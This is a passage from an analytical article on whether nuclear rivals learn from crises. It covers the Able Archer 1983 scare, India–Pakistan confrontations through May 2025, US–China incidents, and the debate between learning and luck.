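American intelligence at first dismissed the scare, concluding in two formal estimates in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was propaganda. Perroots thought this complacent, and his memorandum prompted the Advisory Board's inquiry. The Board's staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials. They concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", but admitted that the depth of the worry was hard to judge. The government kept the report secret until 2015.

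The board's most useful criticism was that analysts in 1984 should have considered what would happen if they were wrong. It argued that they could reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation, but that ignoring a real fear of attack would be far more dangerous than taking a bluff too seriously. The possibility that the fear was real therefore deserved attention even if it was less likely.

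Gordievsky is the other main source for the scare. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent an urgent telegram, which wrongly reported that American bases had gone on alert and said this might be the countdown to a first strike. Nobody has found the telegram. Miles notes that KGB officers in Washington did not remember it, but the Advisory Board says it went to stations in Western Europe, so this is little evidence against it. Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert. His account and the evidence of that alert therefore support each other to some extent, though neither shows what Andropov thought.

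Miles worked from archives in Germany, the Czech Republic and elsewhere in the former Soviet bloc, and from interviews with Soviet officials. The case he builds is strong:

- East German and Czechoslovak officers knew what the exercise would involve and expected nothing worse. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
- Soviet officers listened every hour to the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and they believed they would recognise a real order.
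- The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and did not discuss an attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, said that the exercise never came up.
- General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but no belief that an attack was close.

The National Security Archive answers that Andropov was gravely ill and governed from a hospital bed, so formal minutes would not show the important conversations. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that the Politburo did meet without him in an emergency session about the airliner. The Archive also cites Ustinov's article in *Pravda* of 19 November, which called NATO exercises "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" for war. But Ustinov was writing just before the Pershing missiles arrived, when Moscow had good reason to make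 NATO look reckless.

Some Soviet officers may have denied knowing about Able Archer because they did not recognize the name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who was second in command of the General Staff in 1983, did not remember "Able Archer" when a journalist asked him in 1990, but he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Even so, he said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

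One of Miles's arguments is that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, and that people who feared a disguised attack would not have ended it then. According to the Advisory Board, however, the halt in flying lasted until 10 November and the alert had ended by the 11th. If the board is right, Soviet forces stayed on alert through the most threatening part of the exercise. Miles also published his main article before the Perroots memorandum came out, so he could not address its details about the 4th Air Army.

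Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not think NATO was about to attack, and there is no good evidence that they considered striking first. But the Soviet alert was real. Yesin's recollection fits both points. "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise", he said, but they could not completely rule out a strike. The danger came more from what local commanders on both sides might have done if Minter had raised American readiness than from what Andropov might have ordered.

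The Soviet air force's orders for the alert would help settle this, because they may give the reason for it. So would the telegrams from KGB headquarters and the General Staff's assessments, but Russia keeps most such records closed. Western governments have also been secretive. In 2025, after the CIA won a court case over the original of the Perroots memorandum, the State Department removed the published text, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix, from the online edition of its official history. The National Security Archive put the pages back online that November.

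### Reagan's change of course

On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should assure them it had no such plans. In a speech on 16 January 1984 he called for dialogue with Moscow and stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. Able Archer may have changed his mind, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

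The order of events makes this unlikely. American intelligence did not report the alert in Poland until December 1983, and the first serious British warnings came in 1984. Reagan read a CIA memorandum about the Soviet preparations in June 1984, five months after the speech, and called them "really scary". In November 1983 he was more likely reacting to a year of Soviet talk about war. Other things had also made him think about nuclear war. His officials had played one out that summer in a game called Proud Prophet, and in October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed".

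Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, denied that even the wider scare had mattered. In a CIA record from 1988, which the State Department included in the deleted appendix, he said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. By his account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending, and that neither should influence him. This is hard to reconcile with the diary, in which Reagan wanted to reassure them. Most likely, he already meant to negotiate, and the fear he sensed in Moscow made him more eager to start.

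Torigian draws the more general lesson that leaders learn from what they think happened. Reagan's belief in a war scare, whether or not it was accurate, made him more careful and helped to push him towards a more stable relationship. But nuclear threats looked useful to Nixon and Khrushchev because Nixon wrongly believed they had ended the Korean War and Khrushchev wrongly believed they had settled the Suez crisis.

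Some officials did learn from the exercise. Perroots suggested scheduling it away from the Soviet holiday. In 1984 Colin Powell, then an aide to the defense secretary, warned that another exercise could look like "an intent for use of nuclear weapons".

### Geneva and the risk reduction centres

Reagan's new tone achieved little at first. The Soviet Union had walked out of the missile talks when the Pershings arrived, Andropov died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill. Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and the two leaders met that November in Geneva, where they issued their joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won.

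Reagan had already used almost exactly the same sentence in a radio address in April 1982, well before Able Archer, but this time a Soviet leader signed it with him. This is about as close as the Cold War came to shared learning, since each leader held the belief and knew that the other had publicly accepted it. If Gorbachev was telling the truth when he said the exercise never came before the Politburo, Able Archer can explain very little of what the Soviet side learned. The scare may have given Reagan a reason to look for a partner, but he did not find one until Moscow had a leader who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

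At Geneva they also agreed to study the idea of centres to reduce nuclear risk, which Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had been promoting since the early 1980s. On 15 September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres were a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct easier to see without limiting their arms. Staff would use a permanent link to exchange routine notices, including the warnings of missile tests required by the 1971 accidents agreement. Leaders would still have the hotline for emergencies.

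The centres would probably not have helped much in November 1983. The Warsaw Pact already knew about Able Archer, and the East German defence minister had briefed his leader on it in September. Washington needed to know that Soviet crews were arming their aircraft, and why, but the 1987 agreement did not require either side to report an alert.

The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December dealt more directly with what had frightened Moscow, because it abolished both the Pershing II and the SS-20. The KGB still kept RYAN going until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

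## Later nuclear rivals: India and Pakistan, the United States and China

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, with half a century of superpower experience to study. In an op-ed on nuclear learning for Arms Control Wonk, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed out that latecomers can follow, reject or adapt what earlier nuclear states did, but all of them also learn by doing. *Nuclear Emulation* (2019), an article in The Washington Quarterly, describes Pakistani analysts regularly borrowing Western concepts and language, but the habits of restraint were harder to adopt.

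India and Pakistan had fought over Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. Each holds part of it, separated by a Line of Control. Pakistan wants to change this division. It began its nuclear programme shortly after a crushing defeat by India in 1971. India is the stronger state and mostly wants to keep what it has, so its leaders could hope that the bomb would freeze the dispute. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, called the bomb "the kind of weapon that helps in preserving the peace". In February 1999 he met his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore, and they agreed on steps to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and miscalculation.

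### Kargil, 1999

Leng (2005), in *Realpolitik and learning in the India–Pakistan rivalry*, recounts that Pakistani light infantry and Islamist volunteers had started crossing to the Indian side of the line the previous autumn. They occupied Himalayan peaks above the town of Kargil, which Indian troops left empty every winter. From these peaks they could cut the only road supplying Indian soldiers on the disputed Siachen glacier. The Indians discovered them in May. The fighting lasted nearly three months and killed more than a thousand people, according to The Diplomat (2019).

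Pakistan's planners seem to have relied on the stability–instability paradox, originally a theory about the superpowers in Europe. If both sides fear that a big war could turn nuclear, each may feel safer starting a small one, because it expects the other to avoid escalation. Pakistani officers later told interviewers that low-intensity warfare was the "fashion of the day".

India held back from attacking across the line somewhere easier, and its soldiers instead climbed towards the peaks under heavy fire. Indian air strikes and pressure from President Clinton, who refused Sharif's plea to mediate, eventually forced Pakistan to withdraw. Leng doubts that this proves much about Indian restraint, because the conflict never tested what India would do if it were losing.

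Pakistan had lost, but Pervez Musharraf, its army chief, claimed that the nuclear deterrent had restrained India and that the crisis had brought the United States back into the dispute. Ebert and Blarel call such conclusions "dysfunctional learning" and attribute them partly to the military's refusal to admit failure. Sharif's government held no inquiry, largely because it feared the army. India held one, and Indian officials concluded that they could fight and win a limited war against a nuclear state.

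### Ten months on the border

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India blamed militants based in Pakistan. Critics at home had called the government slow over Kargil, and this time it moved 800,000 troops to the border. Pakistan mobilised too. Musharraf, by now president, promised in January to crack down on militant groups, but in May militants attacked an Indian army compound in Kashmir. Vajpayee talked of a "decisive battle" and Pakistan tested three missiles.

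Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, listed the circumstances in which Pakistan would use its nuclear weapons. They included the loss of much of its territory or armed forces, but also "economic strangulation" and serious internal unrest caused by India. The list was vague enough to deter almost anything, but it also left Indian leaders unable to know which actions would lead Pakistan to use the weapons.

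Neither army attacked, and India began to withdraw in October 2002. The crisis involved less fighting than Kargil, but the forces facing each other were much larger.

The superpowers' experience may have helped a little. American specialists had been visiting India and Pakistan since 1998 to pass on the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis. Early in the stand-off, an Indian general exceeded his orders by moving armour provocatively close to the border, and India replaced him, partly because the United States insisted. In 1962 neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had been able to stop a subordinate in time.

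American help also tempted both sides to escalate. Leng describes "demonstration crises", in which one side raises the danger to bring in a powerful outsider. Pakistan had tried this since 1965. In 2002 Indian leaders noticed that it could work for them too, because Washington had pressured Musharraf.

India's leaders still thought Pakistan's concessions were mostly cosmetic. In 2003 India promised "massive" retaliation for any nuclear attack on its forces, even on troops fighting inside Pakistan. It then developed plans for much faster conventional attacks. Pakistan built the short-range nuclear weapons that Khan and Jacobs discuss.

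### Borrowed devices

India and Pakistan copied many Cold War arrangements. Their directors of military operations have had a telephone line since the 1971 war, and in 2004 the governments agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries. Since 2005 each has had to give the other at least three days' notice of a ballistic missile test. A 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents resembles the one that Washington and Moscow signed in 1971. Unlike the superpowers, India and Pakistan have also promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these every January since 1992.

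These arrangements have survived every crisis, but they are narrow. The rule on missile tests applies only to ballistic missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it, and India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days.

Some Cold War knowledge was also hard to share. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), note that the United States interpreted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding it to help Pakistan with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. And Pakistan had reason to suspect that American safety advice was meant to make its weapons harder to use in a crisis.

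### From Balakot to May 2025

In November 2008, militants backed by Pakistan killed more than 150 people in Mumbai. India considered retaliating, but the risk of nuclear war deterred it. After an attack on its troops in 2016, India sent soldiers across the Line of Control, which it had refused to do during the Kargil war.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed Indian police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then bombed what India called a militant camp near Balakot, outside Kashmir. No nuclear state had ever bombed another's undisputed territory. Pakistan sent its own aircraft and captured an Indian pilot. According to Bell and Miller, India put its nuclear forces on alert and considered firing missiles. Pakistan returned the pilot within days, which gave both governments a way to stop escalating.

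The crisis could easily have ended differently. Narang and Sagan point out that the pilot might have been killed, or Pakistan's bombs might have hit civilians. India's government said its own bombs had killed hundreds, though satellite images suggest they may have missed the building. That claim probably made it easier for India to stop, but it also encouraged a dangerous lesson, much as secrecy about the Jupiter missiles had in 1962. Prime Minister Narendra Modi boasted that India's air force had called Pakistan's nuclear "bluff".

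The next crisis was larger. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India suspended the treaty that shares the waters of the Indus, which came close to Kidwai's "economic strangulation". On 7 May India struck nine sites, some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some. Over the next three days the two sides attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but a minister then denied that there was a meeting.

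The fighting stopped on 10 May, after the two countries' directors of military operations spoke on their long-standing hotline. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, but India denied that anyone had mediated. Modi said that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan also claimed victory and promoted its army chief to field marshal.

Kargil is still the deadliest of these crises, but India has gone further into Pakistan each time it has used force since. In 1999 it fought for peaks on its own side of the Line of Control, and in 2025 it hit air bases across Pakistan. After each crisis, both governments had some reason to think that boldness had worked. They may have learned to fight without losing control, but four cases are too few to distinguish that skill from luck.

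### Do rivals calm down with experience?

The political scientist Russell Leng had described a similar pattern long before. In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), Leng followed six pairs of states through three successive crises each, 18 disputes in all. He hypothesized that governments interpret every outcome as a test of resolve, so they repeat tactics that succeeded, but after a failure they decide they were too soft and bargain harder next time. Leng coded what each side did in each dispute and found a significant shift towards coercion after failure.

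The sample is small, since three crises per pair leave only two intervals in which a lesson could carry over, or twelve altogether. The method also records behaviour rather than beliefs, so it cannot show learning in the strict sense. Leng's hypotheses concerned rivals of roughly equal strength, which India and Pakistan no longer are. In 2001, India had about 1.26 million active troops and Pakistan 620,000, according to Daniel Geller in the same volume as Leng's 2005 chapter. India's conduct has fitted the pattern anyway. It was cautious in 1999 and mobilised quickly in 2001. After gaining little from that mobilisation and doing nothing in 2008, it turned to force.

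*Crisis Learning Games* (Leng 1988) uses four simple games to show why the tougher approach tends to backfire. The games support opening with a cooperative move and then answering in kind, but their players have complete information, which no leader in a real crisis has had. *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (Leng 2000) compares the rivalry between India and Pakistan with those between Egypt and Israel and between the superpowers. The three rivalries produced twelve major crises and seven wars in the quarter-century after 1945, and the lessons leaders drew mostly made the next dispute more hostile. Superpower mediation encouraged the regional rivals to take bigger risks later.

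Michael Horowitz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009) reached a more hopeful result by examining how long states had owned nuclear weapons. It used several statistical models of militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to answer a challenge with one of their own, and the challenges they made were more likely to draw a military response. Both effects reversed over time, which would mean that the early years are the most dangerous.

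But only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and the oldest arsenals belong to a few great powers whose circumstances changed in many ways over time. The superpowers had fewer confrontations after 1962 partly because Berlin was no longer an urgent problem, and a statistical model can't easily separate that effect from the effect of experience with the bomb. India and Pakistan had their heaviest exchange of strikes 27 years after their tests, so experience has not been enough to keep them from fighting.

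Bell and Miller argue in the 2022 chapter that states are bad at learning about nuclear weapons in particular. Secrecy keeps the evidence from most people who could evaluate it, and the military officers who do see it tend to prefer offensive plans. The role of nuclear weapons in any one crisis is also usually unclear. Even if one state does learn restraint, its rival may exploit it. They think this happened in South Asia, where India began with a small arsenal stored in pieces, Pakistan used its weapons as a shield for attacks, and India became more aggressive in response. India's stockpile grew from 25–40 warheads in 2000 to about 150 in 2020, and Pakistan's from 15–20 to about 160.

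The last argument is the best because it explains why one government's good sense may not last. Their account perhaps oversimplifies who learned what. Pakistan's arsenal has grown partly out of fear of a much stronger neighbour, and might have grown without any lesson from Kargil. They also count only calming lessons as evidence of nuclear learning. By Levy's neutral definition, India and Pakistan have learned a great deal, mostly about how to fight under a nuclear threat.

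An earlier article by Bell and Miller, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, suggests caution about statistics on either side. Previous work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs to fight a war. Using methods they considered better, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference. This does not prove the weapons have no effect, since there have been so few pairs of nuclear states. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to have them. Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir and the superpowers' proxy wars both fit this finding well.

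### A collision and a balloon

Since both acquired nuclear weapons, the United States and China have had no crisis as dangerous as these, so they have had less to learn from. Two smaller incidents show how they communicate under pressure.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. At first, American officials had trouble getting anyone senior in Beijing to take their calls. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but diplomats settled the matter with a letter. In it, the American ambassador said that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. Washington did not consider this an apology for the flight,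 but Beijing could present it as one.

The American and Chinese militaries set up a telephone link in 2008. In 2014 they agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, which they extended to the air the following year. The rules partly resembled the superpowers' Incidents at Sea Agreement.

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The same day the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

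American officials thought this was backwards, because they believed a hotline mattered most when the atmosphere was bad. Brezhnev had used the hotline to Washington in 1973 to accuse Israel of treachery. Neither side was close to war over the balloon, though, so the refusal does not show what Beijing would do in a more serious emergency.

### Why Chinese officials distrust crisis rules

Chinese officials and analysts usually begin by pointing out that the encounters happen because American ships and aircraft operate close to China, while Chinese ones seldom operate close to the United States. They argue that rules for safe encounters would make American surveillance less risky and so encourage more of it. They often compare such rules to a seat belt that tempts a driver to speed. Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei, said in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid accidents was for other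 countries' forces to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

American officials tend to want channels that work however bad relations are, while Chinese officials often say that political trust must come first and that a country cannot provoke a crisis and then ask for help in managing it. Li himself was under American sanctions, which China cited when it refused a meeting between him and Austin that June. Refusing to talk can also be a way to punish the other side. Some Chinese strategists also think that transparency favours the stronger military, and that an opponent who is unsure of China's limits will be more careful.

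The seat belt argument resembles the stability–instability paradox, and Leng's evidence that mediation emboldened regional rivals suggests that safety measures can encourage risk. But the EP-3 collision happened before most of the current rules existed, and American flights continued without them. The argument may also weaken as the Chinese navy operates further from home. The Soviet Union accepted rules at sea in 1972, when its ships were following American fleets around the world and had as much to lose from a collision.

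Crisis calls also face a practical difficulty, because China's defence minister does not command its forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping. Whoever answered the telephone in the first hours might have no authority to say anything useful.

The United States Institute of Peace paper *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* reports that Chinese leaders were unhappy with how they handled the 2001 Hainan incident and believe they have since become much better at managing crises. They are also confident that they can contain escalation, which they call "war control". They have little experience to support this confidence, because no fight with the United States has tested it since 2001.

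USIP thinks the Cold War itself encourages such confidence, since people who know only that Washington and Moscow avoided war may assume that Washington and Beijing will too. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test than the Cuban one was. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles from a distant ally, but Xi would find it much harder to retreat because he has tied unification with Taiwan to his plans for national revival. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. It agreed to restore them only in November 2023, when Xi met President Biden in California.

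## Did Washington and Moscow learn, or were they lucky?

The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer dangerous confrontations after 1962 than before, which is the main reason people credit them with learning. But much else changed in the 1960s, and two governments that took terrible risks and were lucky might have left a similar record. Decades of experience with the bomb also did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting.

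### Four crises compared

| | Berlin, 1958–61 | Cuba, 1962 | Alert of 1973 | Able Archer, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Khrushchev's ultimatum, then a dispute over identity papers | Soviet missiles shipped to Cuba in secret | Israel's advance after a ceasefire, then Brezhnev's letter | A NATO exercise at a time of high tension |
| Time to decide | Six months for the ultimatum, sixteen hours for the tanks | Thirteen days | About two hours from letter to alert | Days for Perroots, minutes for Petrov |
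| Communication | Private messages through Bolshakov | Slow letters, radio broadcasts, Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin | Hotline and ambassador, but no consultation before the alert | None about the Soviet alert |
| Worst near miss | Tanks less than a hundred yards apart | The nuclear torpedo on B-59 | Fleets within range of each other in the Mediterranean | The false alarm in September, armed aircraft in November |
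| Lesson drawn | Washington: a confrontation need not become a war | Avoid direct confrontation. Moscow also resolved to catch up in missiles | Each side could conclude that its threat had worked | Reagan: Soviet fear might be real |
| Agreement that followed | None until a four-power agreement on Berlin in 1971 | Hotline and test ban, 1963 | None on alerts | Risk reduction centres, 1987, with only a weak link to the scare |
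| Did the lesson hold? | Partly. Khrushchev gave up deadlines but tried secrecy in Cuba | Mostly | Partly. There were no more worldwide alerts, but no rule against them | Yes, while Reagan and Gorbachev were in office |

No leader in these crises wanted a nuclear war, and each time somebody chose not to answer a provocation or an alarm. Each government also misread the other. Moscow thought in 1961 that the Americans meant to break through the Wall, and Washington thought in 1973 that Brezhnev might really send troops. Afterwards, secrecy kept most officials from learning how each crisis had ended or how dangerous it had been.

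The crises began in different ways. Khrushchev deliberately started the first two to change situations he disliked. Egypt, Syria and Israel did more than either superpower to cause the 1973 confrontation. In 1983, American leaders did not know there was a crisis.

### Other explanations for the calm

If experience made the superpowers careful, crises should have become rarer and milder, and leaders should have stopped repeating old mistakes. Crises did become rarer. Berlin and Cuba came within four years of each other, but eleven years then passed before the 1973 alert and ten more before Able Archer. But the mistakes continued. In 1973 Washington ignored a duty to consult that it had accepted four months earlier, and by 1983 American pilots were deliberately flying at the Soviet border, which Maultsby had done by accident in 1962.

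Soviet leaders preferred to credit nuclear parity, or rough equality in weapons. Steven Weber's *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) notes that in scores of speeches from 1967 to the mid-1970s they linked greater American "realism" to growing Soviet strength. The timing of the crises does not fit that explanation. They eased in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead, and returned in 1973 and 1983, after the Soviet Union had caught up around 1970. Some Americans expected parity to encourage Soviet risk-taking. In 1979 Kissinger said that American nuclear weakness meant it "must exponentially increase". Nye replies that the opposite happened. That is true of direct confrontations with the United States, but Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979.

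Second-strike capability had produced a stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union before the Soviets reached parity, according to *Nuclear competition in an era of stalemate, 1963–1975* (2010). *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four recent books, argues that states should learn that starting a crisis does not pay, because once neither side can win a war, the side defending the status quo usually cares more about the outcome and prevails.

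This fits the dates well. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff in the early 1980s, believed that the United States could have disarmed his country in a first strike as late as 1963. The Berlin and Cuban crises therefore came before the stalemate was secure, and the quiet years came after. Two of the reviewed books argue that a protected force can become vulnerable again, as Soviet command did to the Pershing II. If they are right, even the fear of 1983 fits. The 1973 alert doesn't fit. Neither does the arms race, which makes little sense if both governments thought more weapons could not help them win.

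Weber also thinks the deployments of the 1960s produced détente. He says the Cuban crisis probably helped bring about the test ban, but points out that the much broader détente of the 1970s followed several calm years, so fear doesn't explain it well. Still, a stalemate restrains only leaders who recognise it, so explaining détente by the deployments also requires some learning.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whose argument E-International Relations summarises, gave part of the credit to reconnaissance satellites, which each superpower tacitly let the other fly. Satellites should prevent crises that arise from hidden forces or fear of surprise attack. But American satellites were returning photographs from August 1960, before the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Satellites made SALT I possible by letting each side count the other's launchers, but they could not show whether Brezhnev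 meant his threat. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite raised the false alarm that Petrov dismissed.

Trachtenberg offers another explanation in *A Constructed Peace*, which is that the Cold War became stable because the powers settled the question of Germany, not because anyone became wiser. He argues that Germany had made the Cold War dangerous, above all because West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. His chapter *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010) describes the bargain Kennedy wanted, in which Washington would accept the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany non-nuclear, and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. Soviet leaders understood the offer from mid-1961, but took it as a sign of fear and kept the Berlin crisis going to see what more they could get.

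If Trachtenberg is right, the superpowers should have stopped confronting each other over Central Europe by about 1963 and gone on quarrelling elsewhere. That is roughly what happened. The 1973 alert was about Egypt. The 1983 scare did involve missiles in West Germany, but they were American, and Berlin was no longer in dispute. The Cuban crisis may have helped bring about the settlement, though, if it persuaded Khrushchev to stop asking for more.

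The last rival explanation is a change of leaders. Khrushchev started both early crises, and his colleagues removed him in October 1964. But he had already become more careful in 1963, and Brezhnev's caution in 1973 came partly from watching Khrushchev fail. A change of leader can therefore also be a way of learning. The late 1980s are a stronger case. Lebow describes the view that Soviet leaders' learning was the underlying cause of the Cold War's end, and Janice Gross Stein, in International Organization (1994), called Gorbachev an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner". A new leader may learn faster because he has fewer old positions to defend. He may also bring in people who never learned the old lessons, as happened in Washington in 1981.

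Each side's assured ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and the German settlement explain the calm after 1963 at least as well as learning does. These explanations are hard to separate because the Cuban missile scare, the nuclear stalemate, reconnaissance satellites and the German settlement all came within a few years of each other, in a single rivalry. Learning better explains some details that the other explanations leave open, such as why Brezhnev overruled colleagues who wanted to mobilise.

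### The argument from luck

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus. Acheson had wanted an air strike, so he was partly defending his own advice. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a stronger case for luck in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* by examining what happened below the level of presidents.

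Sagan used American nuclear forces to test two theories of accidents. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can make dangerous technology very safe through discipline, training and backup devices. In normal accident theory, small failures in a complicated system will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Nuclear forces should be a favourable case for high reliability theory, since nobody wants an accidental war and the military has unusual control over its people.

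Sagan nevertheless found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft thinking that war might have begun. An official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile coming from Cuba because someone had run a tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came into view.

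Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such things happen. Adding backup devices makes a system more complex, and the devices may share a hidden weakness that makes them fail together. The parts are tightly connected, so when one fails, others quickly follow. People in the organisation also have their own interests, which limits what the organisation learns from accidents and near-accidents. The Air Force's praise for its own performance in 1962 and the submarine commanders' silence about B-59 support the last point.

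Safety habits can also decay. Toton and Scouras blame complacency for a September 2007 flight in which a B-52 carried six nuclear cruise missiles across the United States. In *On the Brink*, a 2013 review, Sagan complained that American policy too often seemed to be based on the assumption that accidents would not happen.

Weiner (2023) observes that the usual stories about near misses imply that deterrence "fails 'safe'", because cooler heads and technical safeguards tend to prevail. These escapes may instead have been coincidences. The Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) leans toward this second view, finding that individuals have several times averted disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

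Everyone who has explained how a superpower crisis ended well survived it. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, McNamara would probably not have lived to revise his opinions at later conferences, and any survivors would have thought Kennedy's handling of that week reckless. The sample excludes any leaders who managed a crisis in the same way but had worse luck, so the survivors' recommendations are weak evidence that their methods work.

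Surviving four crises proves little about how dangerous they were. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the superpowers would have avoided war in all four about 20 per cent of the time. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance, they would have avoided it about 96 per cent of the time. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by almost five to one, but someone who had good reason to think the risk was high could still think so. Survivors can treat their survival as evidence because the other outcome could also have been observed, since a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some historians alive in the southern hemisphere.

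Near misses are better evidence than outcomes, because survivors can at least observe them. Hellman concludes from incidents like those of 1962 that surviving more than a handful of crises on that scale would take extraordinary luck. But the record of such incidents is incomplete, and the story of B-59 took decades to come out.

Other scholars think the danger is exaggerated. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been prudent. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since Cuba. They have a point about September 1983, when the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once. If officers are regularly sceptical of alarms, their restraint is not luck. But in one account of B-59, a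 signalling officer helped to prevent a launch because he happened to be blocking a stairway, which is hard to call prudence. Luck probably mattered a great deal in October 1962 and much less in 1973. Nobody can say how much it mattered in November 1983, because nobody knows what Soviet crews would have done if Perroots had advised raising the American alert.

### What changed anyway

Luck may have kept a crisis from ending in war, but it can't explain what the governments did next. They set up the hotline, and Brezhnev used it in 1973. Naval officers followed common rules in the Mediterranean that October. Within three months of the 1983 airliner disaster, the Politburo changed its orders on stray aircraft. Leaders' private words, especially the Soviet telegrams about withdrawing the tactical warheads from Cuba, also give some support to the view that the governments learned.

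Missile defence provides the best evidence of a changed goal. Governments want to protect their cities, but a defence that works even moderately well gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. Its owner may also be more willing to strike first, relying on the defence to stop the missiles that survive. Weber reports that most American strategists had accepted this reasoning by the late 1960s. Soviet officials argued about missile defence in 1967, and in 1970 they stopped building the system around Moscow at 64 launchers, well short of what American intelligence thought they had planned. In the 1972 treaty, both governments gave up the goal of defending their whole countries.

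However, Washington and Moscow saw even the agreements of 1972 differently. According to Weber, Soviet leaders thought the Basic Principles were the great achievement of détente, because they seemed to recognise the Soviet Union as an equal. The Americans cared about SALT I and the missile-defence treaty, and hardly noticed the Basic Principles when they signed them. The difference lasted. The START I treaty of 1991, which cut long-range weapons, declares that "strategic stability" is in the interest of both countries, but the two sides could agree on those words without having learned the same lesson. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side used its own version of stability to advance its own arms control agenda.

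Nye describes this learning as "lumpy and discontinuous", because large organisations often learn from a few dramatic events that give shape to many smaller experiences. The Berlin and Cuban crises were such events. He adds that rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can also learn from repetition that cooperation benefits them. In his account, early agreements made later ones easier. Informal meetings of scientists, such as the Pugwash Conferences, reinforced the official steps.

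He also finds that the superpowers learned at different speeds on different issues. They learned faster about the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, than about the arms race. Their most basic rules were to avoid fighting each other directly, to avoid using nuclear weapons and to communicate in a crisis. They followed the first two fairly well throughout the Cold War, but in November 1983 they failed to communicate.

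### The danger of a rosy reading

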